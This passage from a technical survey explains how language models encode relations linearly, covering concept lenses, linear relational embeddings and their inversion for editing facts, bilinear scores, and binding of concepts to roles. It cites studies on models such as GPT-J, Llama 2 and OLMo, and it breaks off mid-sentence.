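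Feucht and colleagues used the weights of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, to remove such interference. Each head has a matrix $V$ that extracts information from the token it attends to and a matrix $O$ that writes the result into the residual stream, so the product $OV$ determines what the head copies.

*Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic* (Feucht, 2026) distinguishes heads that copy literal tokens from heads that seem to copy whole words. The model splits "cardinals" into "card" and "inals". The researchers gave it a text that repeats "I hear the cardinals!" and copied the output of one head at a time into a run on an unrelated text. They called a head a token head if it made "card" more likely as the next token, and a concept head if it made "inals" more likely as the token after that. To test translation, they copied the outputs of 80 concept heads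 from a prompt about a boat into one asking for the Italian for "cloud". Edits like this made the model translate the copied concept almost 40% of the time.

Summing the $OV$ matrices of the top 80 concept heads gives a single matrix, the concept lens:

$$L_C = \sum_{(l,h) \in C} O_{(l,h)} V_{(l,h)}$$

The sum runs over the chosen heads $h$ and their layers $l$. The token lens is the same sum over the top 80 token heads.

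For capitals, the researchers put "She travelled to" before every country and city, so that the model would read each as a place. They recorded the activation at the last token of the name in a chosen layer and multiplied it by the lens. They then computed

$$L\,h_{\text{Athens}} - L\,h_{\text{Greece}} + L\,h_{\text{China}}$$

and checked whether the nearest of all the transformed countries and capitals was Beijing. With raw activations, they skipped the multiplication.

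| Relation | Raw activations | With lens |
|---|---|---|
| Country and capital | 47% | 80% (concept lens) |
| Verb and present participle ("code", "coding") | about 30% | about 80% (token lens) |

The second row comes from the summary on Feucht and colleagues' project page. The paper shows the other relations as charts. The concept lens also worked better for family words such as "uncle" and "aunt", while the token lens suited changes of form such as "quick" to "quickly". Either lens worked for plural nouns, but only the token lens worked for verbs such as "search" and "searches". For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, these lenses did no better than a sum over all the attention heads.

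With the concept lens, the arithmetic on capitals was about as accurate as the model when prompted with five examples. This test was stricter than the original because the question words remained possible answers, and many of the errors on grammatical relations were question words. But the candidates included only words from the same task, not a whole vocabulary. The test also didn't include a comparison with shuffled pairs, so some of the 80% could reflect a general step from countries to capitals combined with each country's closeness to its own capital.

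Each lens uses all 4,096 dimensions, although Feucht and colleagues had expected the lenses to project activations onto a small subspace for meaning. Keeping only the 256 most important dimensions left accuracy about the same. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) proposes more broadly that attention heads create many subspaces in parallel, some of them crucial to particular tasks.

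These results don't show that Llama 2 itself subtracts Greece from Athens. Feucht and colleagues speculate that later feed-forward blocks work on the output of the concept heads, which would make the lens-based offset the same kind of vector that Merullo and colleagues found. The two studies used different models, so a natural next test would be to add the lens-based offset to Llama 2's activations while it answers.

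### How a small network learns an analogy

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (February 2026), Minegishi, Feng and colleagues trained small networks from scratch to see when such an offset appears. They created two groups of ten entities, with each entity in the first group matched to a counterpart in the second. They linked the entities in the first group by random relations and gave their counterparts the same relations, so if entity 1 stands in relation $r$ to entity 2, then 1's counterpart stands in relation $r$ to 2's counterpart.

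The network was given the relations in both groups and most of the pairs of counterparts, each joined by a special token $f$. It then had to complete the remaining pairs, which it could do only by identifying the entity in the second group that played the same role.

A network with a single layer first memorised the training facts, then learned to chain two relations together, and only later solved the analogies. It failed to learn the analogies when there were only 100 kinds of relation, presumably because the entities' roles were then too hard to tell apart, or when the researchers withheld 90% of the counterpart pairs. Networks with vectors of 64 numbers almost never learned them, and networks with 512 did worse than those with 128 or 256. In one setting the network learned the analogies and later lost the ability.

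Minegishi and colleagues explain the ability by two changes inside the network. First, counterparts move closer together in the embedding table, as measured by the Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \|h_i - h_j\|^2$$

The vector for entity $i$ is $h_i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if entities $i$ and $j$ are counterparts and 0 otherwise. Attention copies the source entity's vector to the position of $f$, where the network adds it to $f$, so that target ≈ source + $f$. The cosine similarity between $f$ and the difference target − source rose along with accuracy, for both training and withheld pairs.

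They then gave Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters a similar puzzle in the prompt, using arbitrary symbols. The energy fell in the later layers while the probability of the correct answer rose. This is weaker evidence for an offset than the result in the small network, because the energy measures how close counterparts are, not whether the offsets between them are parallel. If every pair differed by (3, 4), the parallelogram would be perfect, but each pair would still add 25 to the sum. Pairs that are very close together have a low energy even if their offsets point in random directions. Closeness also inflated scores on the original analogy test. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that much of their evidence is correlational and that interventions are still needed.

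### Relations with many subjects per object

In that experiment every entity has exactly one counterpart, and each country has one capital. Birthplaces are different, because many people can share one. Einstein and the actress Hildegard Knef were both born in Ulm. If one offset $r$ took each of them exactly to Ulm, then

$$x_{\text{Einstein}} + r = x_{\text{Ulm}} = x_{\text{Knef}} + r$$

and Einstein and Knef would have to have the same vector. Adding a constant moves every vector by the same amount, so it preserves all the differences between people, while the relation requires those differences to disappear.

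The best compromise is the average offset. Let Einstein be (4, 1), Knef (1, 3) and Ulm (6, 6). The offsets to Ulm are (2, 5) and (5, 3), which average (3.5, 4). Adding this average moves Einstein to (7.5, 5) and Knef to (4.5, 7), each about 1.8 from Ulm and still as far apart as they started. Choosing the nearest city gives Ulm for both only if no other city is closer to either point.

This tolerance explains why word2vec could get from cities to states 69% of the time in Linzen's test, even though many cities share a state. Chicago and Illinois appear in similar texts, so their vectors are already close together. There is no similar reason to expect Einstein's vector to be especially close to Ulm's, since texts about him are more likely to mention Berlin or Princeton. In terms of Korchinski and colleagues' theory, France and Paris differ in roughly the same attributes as China and Beijing,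 while Einstein and Ulm differ in many attributes unrelated to where he was born.

In the opposite direction, from birthplace to person, subtracting the offset from the vector for Ulm gives a single point, which can't be near the vectors for everyone born there. In Linzen's tests, accuracy fell from 69% to 17% when the questions gave a state and asked for a city instead of the reverse. Only one city counts as correct for a question such as "Illinois is to Chicago as California is to what?", although several would fit.

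Symmetric relations are also hard to represent as offsets. If Newton is a contemporary of Leibniz, then Leibniz is a contemporary of Newton, so adding the offset twice should lead back to Newton, which is possible only if the offset is zero. Feucht and colleagues use this argument to explain why they didn't expect the arithmetic to work for opposites. But the word2vec questions always list these pairs in the same order, such as "likely" before "unlikely", so an offset for adding the prefix could in principle work.

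Merullo and colleagues found signs that a language model processes relations differently when several subjects share an answer. They tested GPT-2 Medium on three relations that aren't one-to-one, including the nationality of a named person, which resembles birthplace. The model was right about nationality 73.2% of the time, but the subject didn't become the top prediction before the answer replaced it, the way "Poland" had. This pattern was also missing for the official languages of countries and the kinds that animals belong to. For this comparison, they only read out predictions and didn't try to transfer a vector from one person to another. The pattern was also mostly missing for noun plurals, which are one-to-one, so its absence alone doesn't show that a relation has shared answers. For relations that do, a matrix can shrink the directions in which Einstein and Knef differ, which an offset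 can't do.

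## Relations as matrices

Einstein and Hildegard Knef were both born in Ulm, and a matrix can take their two different vectors to the same point. In the earlier toy example, Einstein was (4, 1), Knef (1, 3) and Ulm (6, 6). Add Newton at (2, −1) and Woolsthorpe at (1, −4), and take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1.5 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ -5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Applying these to a person's vector $s$ gives $Ws + b$. Einstein's first number becomes 1 × 4 + 1.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 6 and his second becomes 2 × 4 + 3 × 1 − 5 = 6, which is exactly the vector for Ulm. Knef's vector also maps to Ulm, and Newton's maps to Woolsthorpe. Both rows of $W$ are multiples of (2, 3). The difference between Einstein's and Knef's vectors, (3, −2), is perpendicular to (2, 3), so $W$ maps it to zero.

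A map of this size has six adjustable numbers, so it can send almost any three people to any three places. Like a probe, it therefore needs to be tested on people who weren't used to fit it.

A map of this form is a linear relational embedding, or LRE. Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed the idea around 2000 for networks that learn facts as triples, with a vector for each concept and a matrix for each relation. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether ordinary language models behave as if they used such maps. They added a constant vector:

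$$o \approx W_r s + b_r$$

Here $s$ is the activation at the last token of the subject's name in a middle layer, and $o$ is the last-layer activation from which the model predicts the object. Each relation $r$ has its own matrix and constant.

### A matrix from eight examples

Hernandez and colleagues mainly studied GPT-J, whose activations are vectors of 4,096 numbers, so $W$ has nearly 17 million entries. Eight example pairs are far too few to determine that many by regression, so the researchers calculated the matrix from the model itself. When GPT-J processes "Miles Davis plays the", it computes the final activation before "trumpet", $o$, from the musician's vector, $s$. This computation can be written as a function, $o = F(s)$. The Jacobian matrix of $F$ contains the rate at which each number in $o$ changes as each number in $s$ changes slightly. A single example is enough to calculate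 all 17 million rates.

With one number instead of 4,096, the Jacobian is just a slope. Let $F(s) = s^2$. At $s = 3$ the value is 9 and the slope is 6, so nearby $F(s) \approx 9 + 6(s - 3) = 6s - 9$. This gives 9.6 at $s = 3.1$, where the true value is 9.61, but 21 at $s = 5$, where it is 25. The same step for the model, starting from a known subject $s_0$, is

$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + W(s - s_0) = Ws + \big(F(s_0) - Ws_0\big)$$

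and the part in brackets is $b$. Hernandez and colleagues averaged $W$ and $b$ over eight subjects, each time putting the other seven in the prompt as worked examples. The average can work for a new musician only if $F$ is close to linear over the whole range of musicians.

The averaged matrix turned out to underestimate how much the output changes. Hernandez and colleagues blame the model's normalisation steps, which rescale vectors, and they multiply $W$ by a constant $\beta$, set to 2.25 for GPT-J. What this does is easier to see in a version from Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, where $\beta$ also scales part of the constant. With $J_i$ as the Jacobian for example subject $s_i$, the map's output is the average over examples of

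$$F(s_i) + \beta J_i (s - s_i)$$

The average of the first term is the same for every new subject, so only the second term can distinguish a trumpeter from a tuba player. If $\beta$ is too small, the map predicts the same instrument for nearly everyone.

### Which relations a matrix can handle

Hernandez and colleagues collected 47 relations with over 10,000 facts, covering factual relations, common sense, word forms, and biases such as the gender that a model associates with an occupation. They kept only the facts that the model stated correctly, and measured faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model give the same most likely next token. In GPT-J, faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the relations. An offset without a matrix, estimated from eight examples, did worse in every category. A map applied to the name's embedding, before any layer had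 run, also did worse.

The clearest failure was the relation from a company to its CEO. No linear method tested exceeded 6% on it, although GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies. The methods did worst on relations whose answers are people or companies, and Hernandez and colleagues suspect that these relations have too many possible answers for a model to encode them linearly in a single layer.

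The pattern persists in OLMo-3-7B, a newer open model from 2025. Rohweder and colleagues estimated maps for 28 of the relations in this model, and the table shows some of the results.

| Relation | Subjects per answer | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Person's native language | 30.6 | 0.92 |
| Country's capital | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| Landmark's country | 9.2 | 0.80 |
| President's birth year | 1.3 | 0.74 |
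| Person's occupation | 26.5 | 0.71 |
| Person's university | 1.3 | 0.59 |
| Company's headquarters | 4.1 | 0.54 |
| Country's currency | 1.3 | 0.40 |
| Person's father | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| Company's CEO | 1.0 | 0.05 |

These figures are probably a little high, because the researchers chose the layer and $\beta$ for each relation using the same subjects they scored. The figure for capitals also comes from fewer than ten test countries.

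A bigger problem is that faithfulness compares only the first token of the answer. For university, OLMo's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map can match the model without identifying where anyone studied. Birth years at first scored a perfect 1.000, because the tokenizer puts a separate space token before a number and both the map and the model predicted the space. Moving the space into the prompt lowered the score to 0.74. Even that overstates how often the map matches the model's full answer, since the tokenizer splits 1743 into "174" and "3", and the first token gives only the decade.

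The choice of layer also matters. In GPT-J, the map from athletes to sports worked from layer 7 to layer 17 and then failed abruptly. The failure disappeared when the prompt consisted of bare pairs such as "Roger Federer tennis", with the sport directly after the name. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that late layers discard facts about the subject to make room for the next word, which in the bare prompt is the sport.

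### Changing the answer by inverting the map

If the model's computation resembles the map, then running the map backwards should show how to change the subject's vector to get a different answer. In the toy example, suppose we want the map to give Woolsthorpe as Einstein's birthplace. The output has to change by (1, −4) − (6, 6) = (−5, −10). The smallest change to Einstein's vector that does this is about (−1.54, −2.31), which moves it to (2.46, −1.31). The map takes this point to Woolsthorpe, even though Newton's vector is (2, −1). Einstein's vector has moved only along (2, 3), so whatever the model encodes at right angles to that direction stays the same.

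The general formula for the change is

$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

where $o$ and $o'$ are the old and new outputs. $W^{\dagger}$ is a pseudoinverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse. The toy matrix has no ordinary inverse because it sends different people to the same place. A real $W$ may have one, but it would greatly amplify the directions that $W$ almost erases. Hernandez and colleagues therefore kept only the directions on which $W$ has a large effect.

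An edit counted as a success if the new object became the model's top prediction. For almost every relation, edits succeeded more often than the map matched the model, plausibly because an edit only has to move the vector far enough for the model's later layers to produce the new answer. Edit success and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.84 across relations when the researchers chose the layer and the rank of the pseudoinverse to suit the edits. The correlation was much weaker when they chose these settings to suit faithfulness, so a map that predicts the model's answers well is not necessarily good for changing them.

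LREs can also recover facts that the model doesn't state. The researchers gave GPT-J prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then had it complete the same sentence. On 11,891 such prompts, the model's top prediction was the true answer 2% of the time. The LRE for the relation, applied to the last mention of the subject, gave the true answer 54% of the time and had it among its top three 71% of the time. The falsehood had evidently changed the model's output far more than it had changed the subject's vector.

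### A direction for "located in France"

The inverted map also gives a direction for a single concept. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, started with a map from cities to countries. They took the activations for "France" as an answer, subtracted the constant, multiplied by the pseudoinverse and averaged:

$$v_{\text{France}} = \text{mean}\big[W^{\dagger}(o - b)\big]$$

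Scaled to length 1, this vector represents "located in France" in the activations of cities. To classify a city by country, they compute the dot product of its activation with each country's vector and choose the country with the largest result. To edit London's activation so that it represents a city in France, they subtract the vector for "located in England" and add the one for "located in France".

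They also changed how they estimated the map. They averaged over all the object's tokens instead of using only the first, and in Llama 2 7B they read the object's activation at layer 21, well before the last layer. The table compares their method with a version closer to the original LRE, a linear classifier trained on the activations, and the mean activation for each answer.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, classification | Llama 2 7B, edits | GPT-J, classification | GPT-J, edits |
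|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted map | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Inverted map, last layer and first token | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Trained classifier | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Mean activation | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

In Llama 2, nearly all of the gain in classification over the trained classifier depends on the changes to the object's activation. The gain in editing doesn't depend on them, since the version closer to the original LRE edits just as well. This fits the earlier point that the best weights for reading a property need not be the best vector to add. A classifier is trained only to read the property, while the inverted map is derived from how the model computes its answer.

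The test for edits was easier than the original one. Chanin and colleagues edited every layer and counted an edit as successful if the new country became more likely than the old one, even if some other word was more likely than both. They also had to leave out one-to-one relations such as capitals, because a concept like "has Paris as its capital" applies to only one country and leaves nothing to test on.

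### Maps fitted in other ways

Fitting the map directly becomes practical with more than eight examples. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* did this in five models, the largest with about 14 billion parameters. It trained a map for each relation on 80% of the entities and tested it on the rest. The score was the mean reciprocal rank of the answer's first token over the whole vocabulary, where first place counts as 1 and second place as 1/2. At the best layer, the average over models was 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies, 0.56 for buildings, 0.55 for programming languages and 0.44 for films.

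Claude, Anthropic's language model, had helped compile these facts, so the researchers repeated the test in three of the models on T-REx, a benchmark built from Wikipedia and Wikidata. The correct token came first in 53% to 55% of cases, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. The test entities were new, but most of their answers had probably appeared in the examples used to fit the map. This makes the task easier, since a map fitted on other people whose answer is "London" can produce that answer more easily than one it was never fitted on, such as "Woolsthorpe". For people, the name's embedding alone gave 0.44, perhaps because surnames hint at nationality and language.

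Faithfulness ignores how confident the model is. If the model gives "past" a probability of 0.99 and a map gives it 0.6, the two still count as matching. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, trained linear maps to reproduce the model's probabilities over a short list of answers, by minimising the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is a measure of how far one distribution is from another, with 0 for a perfect match. If the model's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 and the map's are 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is

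$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.19$$

They applied this to whole sentences, so their results are about relations such as sentence to tense, not person to birthplace. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the maps closely matched the model's answers about tense and truthfulness, with F1 scores of about 0.9 or more, where 1 is perfect. The score for the sentence's language was 0.98 in Llama and 0.62 in Gemma. The score for whether a sentence is subjective was 0.88 in Llama, but Llama's own answers to that question were no better than always giving the most common label, so the map had learned to predict Llama's mistakes.

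An adapted LRE came close to these maps only on truthfulness. Valer and colleagues conclude that the Jacobian method misses linear structure that can be captured by a trained map. However, the two methods needed different prompts, which may explain part of the gap. With the LRE's prompt, the models sometimes favoured one answer regardless of the sentence.

The constant $b$ makes little difference for some relations. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) dropped it and used only the matrix, as Paccanaro and Hinton had done. Over 14 relations between word forms, such as singular to plural, the matrix alone had a faithfulness of 90% in GPT-J, against 95% with the constant. Over other relations, including encyclopedic facts, it had 40%, against 61% with the constant. They also compared plurals with the typical colours of things in a Llama model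 with 7 billion parameters, averaging over German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese.

| Relation | Matrix alone | Matrix and constant |
|---|---|---|
| Singular to plural | 56% | 68% |
| Thing to colour | 19% | 70% |

Adding only the constant to the subject's vector gave 45% for colours. This makes sense because a few colours cover most things, so a constant that favours colour words will often give the right answer. Plurals depend much more on the input, since every noun has its own. First tokens are a concern here too, because a plural often starts with the same token as the singular, but Xia and Kalita report that the matrix generally ranked the correct form above the bare stem.

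### How often the model has seen the facts

Jack Merullo, Noah Smith and others reported in 2025 that LREs are more faithful when a relation's subjects and objects often occur together in the training text. OLMo's training text is public, so Rohweder and colleagues could count the documents that mention each name and correlate the counts with faithfulness across their 28 relations.

| Average over the relation's facts | Rank correlation with faithfulness |
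|---|---|
| Documents that mention the subject | 0.14 |
| Documents that mention the object | 0.57 |
| Documents that mention both | 0.46 |
| Share of the subject's documents that mention the object | 0.55 |

The last row uses totals for each relation. Relations are easier to approximate when their answers are mentioned often, but not when their subjects are. The counts are crude, since a document that mentions Newton and Woolsthorpe pages apart counts in full and one that says "Sir Isaac" may not count at all. The researchers call these associations exploratory. Common answers tend to be languages, countries and sports, while rare ones tend to be people, so the correlation may reflect the kind of answer rather than its frequency.

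Comparisons within one relation avoid that problem. In a further test on capitals, OLMo itself gave the right answer for all 22 countries. The map gave the right capital for 7 of the 9 countries in the original dataset, but for only 5 of the 13 that the researchers added, which appear less often in text. It produced Paris for Morocco and Ivory Coast, and Geneva for Switzerland. The numbers are small, but the mistakes suggest that the map produces another city associated with the country when the model's link to the capital is weaker.

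### A relation, or only a property of the answer?

In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) argue that a map from landmarks to countries simply picks out the country most closely associated with the subject's vector, rather than capturing the relation "is located in". They applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation, first with the original 47 relations and then with 79, in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

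The maps were often interchangeable. Three relations linked a characteristic, a university degree or an occupation to the gender that the model associates with it, and each of their maps scored about 0.65 on all three sets of subjects. The map for occupations even scored higher on characteristics than the map for characteristics did. Relations with countries as answers formed a similar group, whether the subjects were landmarks or languages, and so did antonyms of nouns and adjectives. Maps from unrelated groups scored zero on each other's subjects. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract coarse properties, such as "country of X", instead of specific relations.

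Shared properties would also help explain why the maps can be compressed so much. Stored separately, the 47 matrices contain about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues trained a single model with under a million numbers to generate all the maps from descriptions of the relations, and it beat the separately estimated LREs. On entities left out of training, it did modestly better than always giving the most common answer, with an accuracy of 0.42 against 0.30 on the larger set of relations. When they left out whole relations, it succeeded only if the training data included a nearly interchangeable relation, except in arithmetic. After training on relations such as "plus 6" and "times 9", it generated maps for unseen arithmetic relations with an average accuracy of 0.96, presumably because such relations are arranged in a regular way.

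When two relations often have the same answer, finding that their maps are interchangeable is weaker evidence that the maps don't capture the specific relation. The capital and largest-city relations share 18 countries in the dataset, and in half of those countries the capital is also the largest city, so even a map that perfectly captured "capital" would score about 50% on largest cities. The informative cases are subjects for which two relations have different answers of the same kind. For Einstein, a map that extracts only "a city associated with this person" could not distinguish his birthplace, Ulm, from Princeton, where he died.

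Rohweder and colleagues ran a test of this kind, although they don't discuss the 2025 study. They used the 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. They split the map for each relation, capital and largest city, into a constant and a matrix, then combined the constant from one relation with the matrix from the other. They did the same with athletes' sports and playing positions.

| Relation of the constant | Its own matrix | The other relation's matrix | Constant alone |
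|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 12 of 22 | 12 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| Country's largest city | 12 of 22 | 8 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| Athlete's position | 19 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 7 of 24 |
| Athlete's sport | 22 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 6 of 24 |

Combining the constant for capitals with the matrix from the largest-city relation still produced 12 capitals. So the matrices are largely interchangeable, as Christ and colleagues would expect, and they supply information about the particular country. But the complete map can distinguish a capital from a largest city, at least for about half of these countries and mainly through the constant, so it would be too strong to say that the maps extract only a coarse property.

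Two relations over 22 countries can't settle the question. The father and mother relations would make a better pair because they share 748 subjects and both have people as answers, but their maps hardly ever produce the right name. Rohweder and colleagues had also chosen $\beta$ using an earlier version of the experiment that included many of the same subjects.

They put each subject's name in the neutral prompt "X is known for" and averaged Jacobians as for an LRE, but without a constant. They then measured how high the output ranked the model's answer to, for example, the question about capitals. Their main result was that these scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness across the 28 relations, even though the procedure uses no information about the relation. Linear maps seem to work when the answer is already prominent in the subject's vector. For example, a country's name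 readily brings its capital to mind, but a person's name usually doesn't bring their father to mind.

This general conclusion matters more than the exact procedure. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. In Qwen3 8B, applying the model's final matrix directly to the subject's vector predicted faithfulness better, and changing the wording of the neutral prompt moved the correlation from 0.24 to as high as 0.73. The correlation holds across relations, but within a relation the method was poor at predicting which facts the map would get right, partly because the model confuses people who share a surname. For example, the vector for the actor Barry Sobel produced "Jewish" and "Israel", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel.

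### Scoring two given entities

Often both entities are known, and the question is whether they stand in the relation. A bilinear score answers this with one number computed from the two vectors and a matrix between them:

$$\text{score}(x, y) = x^T M y$$

It is called bilinear because it is linear in each vector when the other stays fixed. An LRE already contains such a score. If $x$ is a person and $y$ a place, the dot product of the map's output with the place is

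$$(Wx + b) \cdot y = x^T W^T y + b \cdot y$$

so $M$ is $W^T$, the matrix with its rows and columns swapped. (Adding a 1 to the end of every person's vector absorbs the constant into $M$.) A language model chooses its next token in much the same way, by taking the dot product of its last activation with one row per token.

The map takes the toy vectors for Einstein and Knef to (6, 6) and the one for Newton to (1, −4). The mapped vectors have the following dot products with the vectors for the two places.

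| Person | Ulm (6, 6) | Woolsthorpe (1, −4) |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein | 72 | −18 |
| Knef | 72 | −18 |
| Newton | −18 | 17 |

A threshold of zero separates true pairs from false ones. We can also go from a city to the people born there by reading down the city's column. In the column for Ulm, both Einstein and Knef score highly. A single offset can't pick out everyone born in a city.

If we fix the place, the score becomes an ordinary linear probe. For Ulm, the weights are $W^T y$ = (18, 27) and the constant is $b \cdot y$ = −27. Einstein's score is then 18 × 4 + 27 × 1 − 27 = 72. Chanin and colleagues' direction for "located in France" is similar but uses the pseudoinverse where this probe uses $W^T$. The two methods can give quite different directions. If $W$ triples the first number and leaves the second unchanged, then for the answer (1, 1) the probe's weights are (3, 1), while the pseudoinverse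 gives (1/3, 1).

A bilinear score can also represent symmetric relations, which defeat offsets. If $M$ equals its own transpose, swapping $x$ and $y$ never changes the score, as a relation like "contemporary of" requires. If $M$ is minus its transpose, swapping them reverses the sign, which suits "died before". Write each person as a death year followed by a 1, and let

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

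The score is then the second person's estimated death year minus the first's. With the toy probe's estimates of 1730 for Newton and 1945 for Einstein, it is 215 for the pair (Newton, Einstein) and −215 for (Einstein, Newton). Subtracting two probe readings is therefore a special case of a bilinear score.

A researcher can use a bilinear score in both directions, but a language model may be able to recall a fact in only one. Models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to complete "B is A", which is known as the reversal curse. For example, a model that has learned where an obscure person was born may not name that person when asked who was born there. LREs also run in one direction, from the name's activation in a middle layer to the answer in the last layer, so a faithful LRE from people to birthplaces is not evidence that the model can recall Einstein when given Ulm.

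### Chains of relations

Some questions need two relations in a row, such as where Newton's teacher was born. On paper, matrices handle this easily. If one map takes people to their teachers and another takes people to their birthplaces, applying both gives

$$W_2(W_1 s + b_1) + b_2 = W_2 W_1 s + (W_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

which is again a matrix and a constant. LREs estimated from a language model don't fit together this way, because the output of one is a last-layer activation and the input of the next has to come from a middle layer. The first link is also likely to be weak if its answer is a person, as with fathers and CEOs.

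Chaining relations may also be hard for the model itself. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* proves a trade-off for small networks that must answer a chain of $k$ questions in one pass, with $R$ relations to choose from at each step. Each entity then has $R^k$ possible answers, or 1,000 for ten relations and chains of three. If entity vectors are too small to hold all these answers in advance, the rest of the network has to store many of the facts in its weights. A network that can write down the intermediate answers avoids this trade-off because it can apply one relation at a time and look up the vector for each new entity. The proof assumes random facts with no regularities to exploit, so chains of real facts may be easier.

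## Storing several concepts in one vector and separating them again

A sentence usually involves several entities, and a model may have to represent more than one of them in a single activation. By the end of the false sentence "Newton taught Einstein", the activation may need to represent both men and which one taught the other. The simplest way to combine vectors is to add them.

### Adding vectors

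Take $k$ vectors of length 1 that point in random directions in a space with $d$ dimensions, and let $s$ be their sum. To test whether $v_j$ is part of the sum, compute the dot product:

$$s \cdot v_j = v_j \cdot v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} v_i \cdot v_j = 1 + \text{interference}$$

Each $v_i \cdot v_j$ is the coordinate of $v_i$ along $v_j$. The squares of a unit vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages $1/d$. The interference is a sum of $k-1$ such coordinates, which are independent and as often negative as positive, so their variances add and its typical size is

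$$\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{d}}$$

For ten vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the interference is √(9/4096), or about 0.05. Vectors in the sum score close to 1 and all others score close to 0, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them almost perfectly, even with 100,000 candidates. With 65 vectors in the sum, the interference rises to about 0.125, and 100,000 candidates would produce three or four false alarms.

Real concept vectors interfere with each other more than random ones do. *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Knittel, Gangavarapu et al., 2024) found that GPT-2's token embeddings are nearly perpendicular overall, but that related tokens, such as different versions of "the", point in similar directions. Suppose that any two physicists have a cosine similarity of 0.3 and that composers are perpendicular to physicists. If we add up the vectors for Bach and nine physicists other than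 Einstein, Bach scores 1, while Einstein scores 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 despite not being in the sum.

The cosine similarities among the 500 Gemma3-27B concept vectors discussed earlier had a standard deviation of 0.281. Nine independent terms of that size would give interference of about 0.84, nearly as large as the signal. A fitted linear probe can do better than a plain dot product because it can give no weight to whatever all physicists have in common.

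Knittel and colleagues also looked for sums in the weights of the smallest version of GPT-2. For each neuron in the first layer, they searched for a set of token embeddings whose sum resembled the neuron's input weights. A neuron with such weights can detect whether any token in the set is present. For over 80% of the neurons, the cosine similarity reached 0.5, in some cases using vectors from attention heads as well. One neuron matched a sum of mostly male first names, such as "Chris" and "Kevin", with a similarity of 0.69.

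These similarities are less impressive than they look, because the model has 50,257 tokens and only 768 dimensions. Even if its token vectors were random, the sum of the 40 closest to an arbitrary target would have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that target. The common themes, such as first names, are better evidence, although tokens with similar vectors would tend to end up in the same set anyway.

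### Binding a concept to a role

A plain sum doesn't record who did what, so Newton + taught + Einstein is the same vector as Einstein + taught + Newton. Averaging the tokens of a word also loses their order. In an example from *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024), "admit" and the Spanish "mitad" (half) would get the same vector.

Binding solves this by combining each concept with a role before adding the results. It is a basic operation in vector symbolic architectures, a family of methods for storing structured information in long vectors. One version uses vectors of 1s and −1s and binds them by entry-by-entry multiplication, written ⊙. The table gives two people and two roles.

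| Concept | Vector |
|---|---|
| Newton | (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1) |
| Einstein | (1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1) |
| Teacher | (1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1) |
| Student | (1, −1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1) |

For "Newton taught Einstein", teacher ⊙ Newton plus student ⊙ Einstein is (2, 0, 0, −2, 0, −2, 2, 0). For "Einstein taught Newton", the sum is (2, 0, 0, 2, 0, 2, 2, 0), so the two sentences now have different vectors.

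To find the teacher in the first sentence, multiply its vector by the teacher vector again. This undoes the binding because 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 are both 1:

$$\text{teacher} \odot (\text{teacher} \odot \text{Newton} + \text{student} \odot \text{Einstein}) = \text{Newton} + \text{leftover}$$

The result is (2, 0, 0, 2, 0, −2, −2, 0), which has a dot product of 8 with Newton and 0 with Einstein, so Newton was the teacher. The leftover term, teacher ⊙ student ⊙ Einstein, is the same kind of interference as before. Here it happens to be exactly perpendicular to both people's vectors, and with long random vectors it would be nearly perpendicular.

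A matrix can also bind concepts. In $Mc_1 + c_2$, the matrix $M$ marks $c_1$ as the first of two concepts, and multiplying by the inverse of $M$ recovers $c_1$. Knittel and colleagues propose that GPT-2's attention heads work roughly this way, using one matrix to unbind what they read and another to bind what they write. They found that the columns of these matrices are nearly perpendicular, as the proposal requires. This is weak evidence, because the columns of a large random matrix are nearly perpendicular too.

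Binding concepts to roles would also explain analogy by offsets. Write $2_1$ for the digit 2 bound to the first position of a sequence, and so on. Then

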